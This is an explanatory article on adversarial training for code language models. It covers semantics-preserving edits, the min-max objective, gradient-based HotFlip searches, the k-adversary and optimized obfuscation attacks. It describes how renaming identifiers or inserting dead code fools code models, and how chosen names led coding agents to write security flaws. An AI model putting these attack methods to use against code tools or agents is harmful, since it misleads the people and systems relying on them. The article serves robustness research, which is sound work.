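# Adversarial training of code language models: the inner worst-case search and Danskin's theorem

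## How a code model is fooled and what adversarial training does about it

A code language model is a neural network that takes source code as input and predicts a label such as "vulnerable", a one-line summary, a function name, or the code that comes next. Adversarial training aims to keep the model's predictions accurate when someone edits a program without changing what it does. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers and began applying it to code around 2020. It alternates between searching for the allowed edit that most increases the model's error and training the model on the edited program. The usual mathematical justification is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization about functions that take the maximum of many others. This justification may not hold for code and needs checking, because a program cannot change by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can.

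Before source code reaches the network, a preprocessing step splits it into tokens, short pieces such as `return` or `index` from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector of real numbers that represents it inside the model. One of the models trained in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) had an input vocabulary of 15,000 entries and embeddings of 512 numbers each. The network computes its prediction from the embeddings by arithmetic with a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights.

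The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. It is near zero when the model gives the right answer a high probability and grows as that probability falls. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeats this step over small batches of examples. The loss also has a gradient with respect to the input. *Adversarial Robustness*, a set of tutorial slides by Mądry and Kolter, explains that training keeps the input fixed and uses the gradient to change the weights so that the loss falls, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change the input so that the loss rises.

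### Edits that change the answer

Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a short Java function that searches a list and returns the position of the first element equal to a given target, or −1 if there is none. The task is to predict the function's name from its body. code2seq, then the leading model for this task, correctly predicts `indexOfTarget`. The researchers then add two logging statements, one that prints "Begin search" before the loop and one that prints "Found" just before the function returns a position. The prediction changes to `search`, probably because the inserted text contains that word. The researchers count the edit as harmless because the function still returns the same value for every input, although the console output changes.

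An edit of this kind, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, is called a semantics-preserving transformation. Another common example is renaming an identifier, a name the programmer chose for a variable, function, field or class. Names are a weak spot because they are informative in ordinary code. A variable called `total` probably holds a sum, and a model trained to minimize average loss over ordinary code will learn that correlation whether or not it also tracks the computation.

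Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested models on programs whose structure was unchanged but whose names had been replaced, either with placeholders such as `var0` or with names from an unrelated piece of code. Performance generally fell as the names went from informative to absent to misleading, and the models' outputs often drifted toward the meaning of the borrowed names. The effect was smaller on a control task, type inference, where nearby code already revealed the answer. The models tested included GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which are old by the standards of late 2026, so the study leaves open how large the effect is in current flagship models.

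How much damage an edit does also depends on the task. In *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for automated program repair, renaming local variables lowered the Pass@10 scores of five fine-tuned models by 50.5 to 57.31 percent. Pass@10 counts a bug as fixed if at least one of ten generated patches works. Inserting a log statement, the edit that misled code2seq, did less harm there.

The sensitivity persists in coding agents, programs that let a language model read and edit whole repositories. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often renaming identifiers in a source file led an agent to write code with a particular security flaw. Averaged over six agents, deliberately chosen names led to the flaw in 31.1% of cases, random names in 11.8% and neutral names in 6.6%. The rate with the original names was 0%, but this partly reflects selection, since the researchers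 kept only files on which the agents had avoided the flaw in ten trial runs. The neutral names are therefore the fairer baseline, and the deliberately chosen names led to the flaw nearly five times as often. All six agents ran the same mid-sized open model, Qwen-3.5-27B, so the averages cover six pieces of agent software but only one model.

The gap between chosen and random names also matters for training. When a few renamings are much more harmful than the rest, training on random ones will seldom include them. Random renamings would be enough if all were about equally harmful.

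### The objective and the loop

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,L(\theta,x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $x$ is a program, and $y$ is the right answer, such as the function's true name. $L$ is the loss, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of programs and answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$. A search function with an oddly worded log message is rare in $\mathcal{D}$, so a model can fail on it and barely raise the average loss.

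Adversarial training puts the worst case inside the average. Ramakrishnan and colleagues took the formula from work on images and applied it to programs:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\max_{z\in U(x)} L(\theta,z,y)\,\Big]$$

The perturbation set $U(x)$ contains every edited version $z$ of $x$ that the adversary may choose. A maximizer is a member of $U(x)$ with the highest loss, and there may be several. The robust loss is this highest loss as a function of the weights. The answer $y$ stays the same inside the maximum because an edit that preserves the program's behaviour should not change the right answer.

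The maximum is inside the minimum. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that the adversary therefore moves second, with full knowledge of the weights, and can tailor the edit to them. A low robust loss thus means that no edit in $U(x)$ produces a high loss, however an attacker finds it. It guarantees nothing about edits outside $U(x)$.

The loop that pursues this objective is short.

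```
repeat:
    draw a small batch B of pairs (x, y)
    G = 0
    for each (x, y) in B:
        # step 1, the inner search: keep the weights θ fixed
        z = the highest-loss program in U(x) that the search finds
        # step 2, the weight update: keep the program z fixed
        G = G + gradient of L(θ, z, y) with respect to θ
    θ = θ − (η / |B|) · G
```

The learning rate η sets the length of the step, and |B| is the number of pairs in the batch.

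Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, which starts at 0.5, and the perturbation set holds two programs, the original with loss $(\theta-1)^2$ and a renamed version with loss $(\theta+1)^2$. The losses are 0.25 and 2.25, so the inner search picks the renamed version. The gradient of its loss is $2(\theta+1)=3$, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 0.2. The loss on the renamed version falls to 1.44, while the loss on the original rises to 0.64. The robust loss, which is the larger of the two, therefore falls from 2.25 to 1.44. Ordinary training on the original alone would have moved the weight toward 1 and raised the loss on the renamed version.

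The search is trivial with two candidates, but with a realistic perturbation set it usually returns a program whose loss is high, though perhaps not the highest. Ramakrishnan and colleagues make this explicit by writing the practical objective as a maximum over the programs that the attack actually produces, a subset of $U(x)$. Training then lowers this maximum, which can never exceed the true robust loss but may be well below it, so a low final value can result from a weak search as well as from a robust model.

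Practitioners also tend to include the ordinary loss in the training objective, because training only on worst cases tends to reduce accuracy on unedited inputs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues weighted the ordinary loss at 0.4 and the adversarial loss at 0.6 in their code experiments.

### Projected gradient descent on images

The model for all this was Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their perturbation set is simple: every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a limit ε. The inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, here climbs the loss:

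$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

At each step $t$, the method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and keeps only its sign, so every pixel moves by the same amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then keeps the total change within $S$, the set of allowed changes, by moving any pixel that is beyond the limit back to it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers trained with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, and started each search at a random point within the limit.

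A wide network trained in the ordinary way classified 95.2% of unedited test images correctly, but only 3.5% of images after a 20-step PGD attack. With adversarial training, the same network scored 87.3% on unedited images and 45.8% under attack. The quality of the inner search mattered a great deal. A network trained against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step as large as the limit allows, scored 95.1% against that attack and 0.0% against PGD, because it had adapted to the narrow range of images that the weak search produced.

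PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues therefore restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that a better gradient-based search would gain little, although they acknowledge that an isolated higher peak could still exist.

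PGD relies on intermediate points between inputs. There are intermediate shades between two greys, but there is no program halfway between one that names a variable `i` and one that names it `index`. Adversarial training methods for code therefore keep the training loop but must replace PGD with another way to search for worst-case inputs.

### Augmentation and stored attacks

Researchers use "adversarial training" for several procedures that differ in how they produce the edited program. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), for instance, describes "adversarial training through data augmentation", which adds automatically disguised malicious snippets to the training set. In the stricter sense that comes from the min-max objective, the current weights must determine which edited program the model trains on.

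Random data augmentation fails that condition. It applies a randomly chosen transformation to each program and trains the model on both the original and the transformed version. The model sees more variety, but the random draw does not target its weaknesses. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used this as a baseline, along with an intermediate method that inserts random words but still trains on the transformation with the highest loss. The full method also uses the gradient to choose the inserted words. Comparing these variants tests whether robustness requires the worst-case choice or whether variety alone is enough. In their experiments, the full method was the most robust against gradient-based attacks.

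Adversarial training works like data augmentation, but trains on the most confusing version of each example, so Mądry and Kolter raise the possibility that it is an "ultimate" form of augmentation. They also show that its results differ. Augmentation usually improves accuracy on ordinary test data, but their adversarially trained image classifier remained consistently less accurate on that data than the ordinary one.

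Another procedure is to attack a finished model once, store the programs that fooled it, and retrain on them. But retraining changes the weights that the search attacked, so the stored programs may soon be easy for the model while others that were harmless before become the worst. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, also fixed their training data in advance, but without attacking the model first. They built 32 perturbed datasets with typing errors, synonyms and rephrased sentences, and fine-tuned six models on each. The perturbations changed only the English prompts, not the code. Their measure of performance lost to perturbation usually fell by around 4 to 6 percent, while the ordinary score dropped by around 1 to 3 percent. Preparing data once takes little computation and evidently helps, but it does not minimize a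 robust loss, so Danskin's theorem does not apply to it.

### The step that needs a justification

In the single-weight example, the weight is now 0.2 and the renamed version still has the higher loss. A second round moves the weight to −0.04, where the loss is 1.08 for the original and 0.92 for the renamed version, so the original is now the worst case. In the third round, the search picks the original and the update raises the weight to about 0.17. This increases the robust loss from 1.08 to 1.36, although a much shorter step in the same direction would have lowered it.

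The gradient in each round came from one program, as if that program were a given. Yet the search chose it by looking at the weights. If $z^*(\theta)$ denotes the program that the search selects at weights $\theta$, the robust loss on one example is

$$\phi(\theta) = L(\theta, z^*(\theta), y)$$

and $\theta$ enters it twice, directly and through the choice of program. The update follows the first route and ignores the second. For code the second route does not even have an ordinary derivative, because the selected program stays the same for a while and then jumps to another.

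Adversarial training needs a descent direction for the robust loss, a direction in weight space along which a sufficiently small step lowers the loss. To find one, it computes the gradient at the worst-case program, treating that program as fixed even though it depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues concede that "a priori, it is not clear" that the gradient at the worst-case input supplies a descent direction, and they turn to Danskin's theorem, which guarantees that it does under certain premises.

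## Which changes to a program the adversary may make

The robust loss and Danskin's theorem both concern a maximum over the perturbation set $U(x)$, so it matters which edited programs the set contains. For images, the set is defined by a limit ε on the change in each pixel. Subtracting the original from an edited image shows whether the edit is within the limit, and if ε is small, people still see the same picture, so the label still applies. Attacks on text models commonly replace each word with a substitute, such as a synonym, from a list specific to that word.

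Neither a limit on the number of changed tokens nor an independent list of substitutes for each token suits code. Token counts measure distance poorly, since replacing the single token `<` with `>` can reverse a program's logic, while renaming a variable that occurs twelve times changes twelve tokens and leaves the behaviour alone. Substitutes can't be chosen independently because a renaming has to change the declaration and every use together, as Bielik and Vechev (2020) point out in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*. Ramakrishnan and colleagues add that code has no equivalent of a change too small for people to notice, so they limit the adversary by what the program does rather than how it looks.

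An edit of this kind may fool people as well as models. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) used renamings such as `n` to `_lastNSecs` and `fibfib` to `smoothArea`, and warns that they can give readers a wrong idea of what the code does. The program's behaviour therefore has to determine the right answer for code, whereas human perception does so for images.

*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen et al., 2023) sets three requirements for an adversarial program: it must mislead the model, have valid syntax, and give the same results as the original on the same input. The last two define the perturbation set, while the first only measures how well an attack did within that set.

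### Keeping the behaviour or keeping the answer

The training objective reuses the original answer $y$ for every program in $U(x)$, so an edit has to preserve that answer. Preserving the program's behaviour is only a means to that end. Bielik and Vechev permit some edits that can change behaviour. Their models infer types in JavaScript and TypeScript, for example whether an expression is a number or a string. Besides renamings, the permitted edits include changing `2` to `7`, `"get"` to `"load"` and `true` to `false`, and giving a function an extra parameter. Changing `2` to `7` usually alters what the program computes, but both are numbers, so the type to be predicted stays the same.

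They call such edits label-preserving, where the label is the right answer. They require a semantics-preserving edit to keep both the program's behaviour and the label, so the label-preserving edits strictly include the semantics-preserving ones. The larger set gives the adversary more choices, but it fits only one task. If the number is a buffer size, changing it can create or remove a memory overflow, so a vulnerability detector should sometimes change its answer.

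Edits that may change the answer require an oracle, a procedure that computes the new answer. Bielik and Vechev note that the oracle usually has to analyse or run the program, which is computationally intensive, and they prefer edits that preserve the answer wherever these are available.

### The k-adversary and programs with holes

Ramakrishnan and colleagues build their perturbation set from a short list of transformations. A k-adversary applies a sequence of $k$ of them, and chooses both the sequence and its parameters, such as the new name in a renaming. If $q$ is one such sequence with its parameters, and $Q^k$ contains all of those of length $k$, the set is

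$$U_k(x) = \{\, q(x) : q \in Q^k \,\}$$

Their algorithm starts with the original program as its best candidate, so it returns the program unedited if no edit raises the loss.

The transformations work on the abstract syntax tree, the tree that a parser builds from the program's text. Most of them first leave a hole where a name or a piece of text will go. For example, renaming both variables in `if (x > 0) y = false` first produces `if (□₁ > 0) □₂ = false`. This result, called a program sketch, separates the structure of the edit, which has few options, from the choice of words, which has thousands.

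| Transformation | What it does | F1 points lost |
|---|---|---|
| AddDeadCode | Adds `if (false) { int □ = 0; }` at the beginning or end | 7.7 |
| InsertPrintStatement | Adds a statement that prints `"□"` at the beginning or end | 6.1 |
| WrapTryCatch | Encloses the body in a try/catch statement that passes any exception on; □ names the exception | 9.4 |
| RenameField | Renames one field to □ | 5.4 |
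| RenameParameter | Renames one parameter to □ | 3.0 |
| RenameLocalVariable | Renames one local variable to □ | 2.2 |
| ReplaceTrueFalse | Replaces one truth value with an equivalent expression, such as `("□" == "□")` for `true` | 0.7 |
| UnrollWhile | Copies the body of one while loop out of the loop once; leaves no hole | 0.0 |

The last column comes from an ordinarily trained model that reads Java methods as token sequences and predicts their names. F1 measures the overlap between the predicted and the true words of a name, and this model scored 37.8 on unedited code. The three edits that insert new code lowered F1 the most when a gradient-based search chose the words. The transformation picks the site at random, for example which local variable to rename, so this adversary controls the kind of edit and the word but not the site.

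### Counting the set

Suppose a function has four variables that the adversary may rename, and the vocabulary offers 10,000 names. The number of renamings is

$$10{,}000^4 = 10^{16}$$

Requiring the four names to differ lowers the count only to about $9.994 \times 10^{15}$. A computer that evaluated the loss on a million programs per second would need more than 300 years to try them all.

The k-adversary's set can be much smaller. Seven of the eight transformations have one hole each, and the eighth has none. With $k=1$, a vocabulary of 15,000 entries and the sites already fixed, there are at most $7 \times 15{,}000 + 1 = 105{,}001$ edited programs. With $k=5$ there are $8^5 = 32{,}768$ sequences of transformations, and a sequence with five holes can be filled in up to $15{,}000^5 \approx 7.6 \times 10^{20}$ ways.

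Code is harder to search than images because a vocabulary has no built-in order in which neighbouring names have similar effects. Size alone does not explain the difficulty. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values. If each may change by at most 8, it can take up to 17 whole-number values, so the set holds up to $17^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{3780}$. Projected gradient descent can still handle a set of this size because nearly identical images have nearly identical losses.

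The set is finite if both the vocabulary and the program length are limited. With $V$ tokens and a maximum length of $N$, there are at most $V + V^2 + \dots + V^N$ token sequences, and only some of these are valid programs. A bound on $k$ together with a finite choice of words also keeps the set finite. Without such limits, the adversary can insert `if (false) { int a = 0; }` any number of times, and each insertion produces a new program with the same behaviour. Bielik and Vechev therefore allow for infinitely many changes. Names of unlimited length also make the set infinite.

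A finite set of programs always contains one with the highest loss, which matters for Danskin's theorem. An infinite set may not, because its losses could be 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. A model that cuts off its input after $N$ tokens receives only finitely many different inputs, so its loss has a highest value even when the set of programs is infinite.

### Cases that strain the definition

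The right answer may depend on a variable's name, even though renaming is the standard example of a harmless edit. For example, `return price * 0.9` should be summarized as "apply the staff discount", and `return weight * 0.9` as "subtract the packaging". Renaming can turn both into `return a * 0.9`, so the two perturbation sets share a member even though the right answers differ. The probabilities a model gives the two summaries for this shared program add up to at most 1, so at least one summary gets at most 1/2. With the usual loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability, at least one of the two functions therefore has a robust loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ or more, whatever the model's weights are.

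It is hard to tell from experiments how often this happens. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), hiding the names lowered accuracy on summaries of single methods by about 9 to 12 points, and summaries that had stated a purpose, such as caching, often turned into line-by-line narration. Some of that loss may come from missing information and some from a weakness of the models. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) points toward the second explanation. Random names cut the summary score of a text-only model with seven billion parameters by 15.2%, but the score fell by only 0.3% when the model also received a graph of the program's structure. However, the test kept the names of external library calls, which can reveal a lot about a function's purpose.

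Renaming a variable can change what the program does if the new name is already in use. For example, renaming `price` to `total` in `total = total + price` produces `total = total + total`. Ramakrishnan and colleagues require different holes to receive different words, so two renamed variables can't get the same name. A tool must also check that each new name is neither already in the program nor a reserved word of the language.

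Some programs use reflection, which means they look up their own variables or fields by name while they run. A Python example in *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification* (2026) fetches a value with `instance.__dict__.get(self.name)`, where `self.name` holds the attribute's name as a string. A tool that renames only identifiers will leave the string unchanged, and the lookup will fail. Renaming a field also affects code outside the function. Ramakrishnan and colleagues work with single methods, but the class declares the field elsewhere, so their RenameField preserves behaviour only if the rest of the class changes to match.

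In vulnerability detection, the adversary's edits must also preserve the vulnerability. Du and colleagues describe an attacker who wants the model to label a program "non-vulnerable" while the program remains vulnerable. If an edit repairs the flaw, for example by catching an exception that used to crash the program, "non-vulnerable" becomes the correct label. Counting that edit as a successful attack overstates the model's weakness, and training on the edited program with its old label teaches the model something false.

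### Why tools use a list of safe edits

Ideally, $U(x)$ would contain every program that behaves like $x$. No algorithm can decide membership in that set for all programs. To see why, take any program P with an input w, and compare two functions:

```
f():  return 0
g():  run P on w, then return 0
```

If P stops on w, both functions return 0 and are equivalent. If P runs forever, g never returns and the two functions differ. A general test for equivalence would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

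Equivalence checkers exist for restricted kinds of program. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) describes them as typically sound but incomplete, meaning that they are right when they declare two programs equivalent but fail to recognize some equivalent pairs. Tests have the opposite limitation, because one failing test proves that two programs differ, but no number of passing tests proves that they agree on every input.

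Researchers therefore start from a list of edits and argue once for each kind that it is safe. Ideally, the argument is a formal proof. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (Feng et al., 2025) cites one for control-flow flattening, which rewrites a program's branches and loops as a single loop that selects the next block of code. The proof uses CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

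Most edits have much weaker support. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 121 transformations from 45 papers. Renaming appeared in 86.5% of the papers and dead code in 64.5%, but changes to library calls in only 6%. Several of the transformations preserve a program's behaviour only under certain conditions. Replacing `i++` with `++i` makes no difference on a line of its own, but `x = i++` stores the old value of `i` and `x = ++i` stores the new one. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` is safe for whole numbers but not for strings, because the plus sign joins them in order. Adding a print statement directly after a `return` stops a Java program from compiling.

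A short list also leaves out many equivalent programs, and a model with a low robust loss may still fail on them. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested rewrites that are more natural than the six synthetic edits common in earlier work. The mean success rate of current coding agents fell from 32.8% on the original code to 19.1% on the rewritten code.

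### What checks of published edits found

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, took 39 supposedly behaviour-preserving transformations from the shared code of four publications. They applied them to C and C++ functions from the vulnerability dataset Devign and inspected up to 20 edited functions for each transformation. They found that 23 of the 39 changed the code's behaviour. One moved the declaration of a loop variable into the first of two loops, which left the variable undefined in the second. A renaming tool overlooked assembly code embedded in C functions.

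The result counts transformations that failed at least once, so it does not measure what share of edited programs was broken. Some failures also came from using the tools on code that their developers had not anticipated. But the 16 transformations that passed are not proven safe, because a transformation that is correct on all twenty examples could still have a failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

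*NatGVD* (2025) reports better results on the same dataset, Devign. Every transformed file compiled, and two of the researchers compared 100 randomly chosen files with the originals and found no change in behaviour. If they missed nothing, the failure rate is below about 3%, with the same confidence. Edits written freely by a language model are riskier. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) reports that LeetCode, a website that tests submitted solutions, rejected most of the programs that a Llama model had edited.

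Even a low failure rate may be too high for adversarial training, because the inner search favours candidates with high loss rather than sampling the set evenly. If one candidate in a thousand is invalid and the search compares 10,000, about ten of them will be invalid. When an edit changes a program's behaviour so much that the old answer no longer fits, a good model gives that answer a low probability, so the loss is high. The search therefore tends to select these invalid programs.

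One direct measurement suggests that checking whether edits preserve a program's behavior can reduce an attack's measured success rate only slightly. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) compiled and ran the edited programs, and accepted an attack on a vulnerable function only if the same kind of runtime failure still occurred. This check lowered the attack's success rate from 97.83–98.82% to 96.35–97.62%. But the calculation excluded programs that did not compile or gave no reliable result, so it does not cover edits that broke the program outright.

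## How the worst-case program is searched for

Adversarial training needs a high-loss version of every program it trains on, but a function with four renamable variables can have about $10^{16}$ renamed versions, far too many to try. Practical searches either use the gradient to estimate which new names would increase the loss most, or evaluate up to a few thousand candidates, using the results so far to choose what to try next. Researchers call a search white-box if it uses the model's weights and black-box if it uses only the model's outputs. Whoever trains a model has its weights and can use either kind.

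### Estimating the effect of one swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard estimate for tokens and used it to attack a news classifier that read text character by character. In one example, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the prediction from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

To derive the estimate, take one position in the input and hold everything else fixed. The loss is then a function $\ell$ of the embedding at that position. Let $e_a$ be the embedding of the current token, $e_b$ the embedding of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of $\ell$ at $e_a$. For a small move, the change in a function is approximately the gradient times the move:

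$$\ell(e_b) - \ell(e_a) \;\approx\; g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

The search picks the token $b$ with the largest estimate $g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$, where $e_a$ is the current token's embedding and $e_b$ is the candidate's. Suppose $g = (2, -1)$ and $e_a = (1, 0)$. A candidate with embedding $(2, 1)$ has an estimate of $2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 1 = 1$, and a candidate with embedding $(1, -3)$ has an estimate of $2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 3 = 3$, so the search picks the second. Because $g \cdot e_a$ is the same for every candidate, the search can rank them by $g \cdot e_b$ alone.

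This method is fast because it needs only one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient at every position. The remaining multiplications take little compute. Computing the exact losses for 15,000 words at each of 12 positions would take 180,000 forward passes.

Renaming a variable changes all its occurrences together, so the estimate for a new name is the sum of the estimates at those positions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues average the gradients instead, which gives the same ranking.

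To choose several swaps in a row, Ebrahimi and colleagues use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial edits and extends each one. The search recomputes the gradient after every swap and adds up the estimates. With a beam of 10 and changes limited to 10% of the characters, it made the news classifier mislabel more than 90% of articles, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 0.9 confidence.

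### When the estimate picks the wrong token

The approximation holds for small moves, but replacing one token with another is rarely a small move. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the current token is at 0, and moving to $e$ changes the loss by $e + e^2$. The gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimated change is $e$.

| Candidate | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| $e = 1$ | 1 | 2 |
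| $e = -3$ | −3 | 6 |

The search picks the first candidate, although the second raises the loss three times as much. The estimate has the wrong sign for the second candidate, so the search ranks it below leaving the token unchanged. For a pixel that moves by 0.01, the estimated change in loss is 0.01 and the true change is 0.0101. The estimate is close here because the term it neglects grows with the square of the distance.

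A common remedy is to compute the true loss for the few candidates with the highest estimates. This works if the worst token is among them. In a vocabulary of thousands, a token like $e = -3$ would rank near the bottom, so the shortlist would miss it.

Estimates for separate sites can also miss an interaction between them. If $u$ and $v$ are the moves at two sites and the loss changes by $uv$, both gradients are zero at the starting point, $u = v = 0$. The estimated effect of each single swap is therefore zero, which is correct, but making both swaps, so that $u = v = 1$, raises the loss by 1.

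Despite these failures, the estimate is much better than guessing. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues attacked their ordinarily trained token-sequence model, renaming a parameter to a random word lowered F1 by 0.3 points, while renaming it to the word with the highest estimate lowered it by 3.0. For the name of an exception in an added try/catch statement, the losses were 2.5 and 9.4 points. The gradient did not always help. Renaming a field lowered code2seq's F1 by 2.0 points with either method. These experiments compare the chosen words only with random ones, so they don't show how much the most damaging word would have lowered F1.

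### Enumerating the edits and filling the holes

The gradient can rank words for an existing position, but it can't propose a new statement or move an old one, as Bielik and Vechev point out. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore divide the work. Their Algorithm 1 enumerates the sequences of transformations and uses the gradient only for the words:

```
best = x
for each sequence of k transformations:
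    sketch = x after these transformations, with holes for the words
    words = the choice with the highest gradient estimate
    if loss(sketch filled with words) > loss(best):
        best = sketch filled with words
return best
```

With $k=1$, the search might start from `if (x > 0) y = false`, which has a loss of 0.3 in this example. The algorithm might first rename `y`, which gives the sketch `if (x > 0) □ = false`. It puts a placeholder token in the hole (□), computes the gradient there, and picks the word with the highest estimated loss, say `count`. If the filled program has a loss of 0.9, it becomes the new best. The algorithm then adds dead code to the original program and fills that hole in the same way. If the result has a loss of 0.7, the renamed version remains the best. After trying all eight transformations, the algorithm returns the best program.

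The algorithm compares sequences by their true losses, but it chooses words using only the estimate and never tries a second word for the same sketch. With $k=1$, it computes the true loss of at most eight edited programs, out of a set that can contain 105,001. Each sequence takes about two model evaluations, one for the gradient and one for the loss of the filled program.

With $k=5$ there are 32,768 sequences, too many even for this shortcut, so the researchers drew ten at random for each test program. To check whether ten were enough, they attacked an adversarially trained model with larger samples. Its F1 score was 29.7 with ten sequences, 27.9 with thirty and 27.4 with fifty, so they concluded that the attack had nearly reached its full strength. These scores show that more random draws add little on average. They are weaker evidence about rare sequences, because fifty draws have only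 about a 0.15% chance of including any particular sequence.

### How hard the search is in theory

Ramakrishnan and colleagues also prove that the k-adversary's problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in this class. PSPACE includes NP, the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, and most researchers believe PSPACE is strictly larger.

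The proof starts from finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a limited number of states, and accepts the string if it ends in one of its accepting states. Dexter Kozen showed in 1977 that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any string is acceptable to all the automata on a given list. The proof turns this question into a question about program edits:

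1. Write a program with one variable for each automaton, and assign each variable the automaton's starting state.
2. Define a transformation that takes a letter and replaces every assigned state with the state that the automaton enters after reading that letter. Define a second transformation that changes nothing, so that shorter strings count too.
3. Let the loss be 1 if every variable holds an accepting state, and 0 otherwise.

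A sequence of $k$ edits now corresponds to a string of at most $k$ letters. The highest loss is 1 exactly when the automata all accept such a string, so an algorithm for the adversary's problem would also solve Kozen's.

For the argument to work, $k$ must be large enough to cover the shortest common string, which can be very long. Suppose the only letter is `a`, one automaton cycles through two states, another cycles through three, and each accepts in the last state of its cycle. The first accepts strings of 1, 3, 5, ... letters and the second accepts strings of 2, 5, 8, ... letters, so the shortest common string has 5 letters. Ten such automata whose cycle lengths are the first ten primes have only 129 states in total, but their shortest common string has 6,469,693,229 letters. In general, $m$ automata with up to $n$ states each have at most $n^m$ joint states, so the proof uses $k = n^m$.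 This value is exponential in the number of automata, but it can be written with few digits.

The theorem does not apply to the adversaries in the experiments, which make $k=1$ or $k=5$ edits. If $k$ grows only polynomially with the size of the program, and the edits and the loss are quick to compute, then a proposed sequence of edits is quick to check and the problem is in NP. Ramakrishnan and colleagues contrast their result with images, where finding an adversarial example is NP-complete, but the contrast depends on allowing an exponentially long sequence of edits. For small $k$, the search is difficult in practice because of the size of the vocabulary and the number of holes that must be filled at the same time.

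### Choosing the sites together with the words

Algorithm 1 picks the site at random, so the best word at that site may do less damage than an ordinary word elsewhere. *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which replacing a randomly selected variable with `virtualname` left a model's prediction unchanged. Once the attack also chose the site, it fooled the model.

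The most effective names to change depend on the task. Du and colleagues restricted a renaming attack to names in particular kinds of statement. For code summarization, renaming the method and its parameters succeeded in 61 to 89% of cases, depending on the setting, while renaming variables in `return`, `if`, `throw`, `try` or `for` statements succeeded in 23 to 35%. For clone detection, which asks whether two pieces of code do the same thing, renaming in `for` statements was the most effective.

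Srikant and colleagues write both choices as one optimization problem. A vector $z$ has a 1 at every position that the adversary changes and a 0 everywhere else. For each position $i$, a second vector $u_i$ has a single 1 that marks the new token. If $P$ is the original program, written in the same way, the edited program is

$$P' = (1 - z)\cdot P + z \cdot u$$

with at most $k$ sites changed. Where $z$ is 0 the original token stays, and where $z$ is 1 the new token replaces it. All occurrences of a variable share one choice.

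The search then lets these entries take any value between 0 and 1, so that projected gradient descent can adjust them in small steps. An intermediate solution might be 30% `i` and 70% `index`, which is not a program. At the end, the method treats the values as probabilities and samples sites and tokens from them. It therefore returns a real program, unlike a search that stays in embedding space.

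The researchers compared two ways of taking the steps. Joint optimization, which they ran for ten iterations, updates the sites and tokens together. Alternating optimization updates the sites with the tokens held fixed, then the tokens with the sites held fixed. It needed only three iterations. They also tried smoothing, which replaces the loss at a point with its average over ten random points nearby. This evens out small bumps in the loss that could trap the search.

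| Search | Success with one site | Success with up to five sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues' search | 19.87% | 37.50% |
| Alternating | 23.16% | 43.53% |
| Joint | 23.32% | 41.95% |
| Alternating with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% |
| Joint with smoothing | 23.95% | 48.70% |

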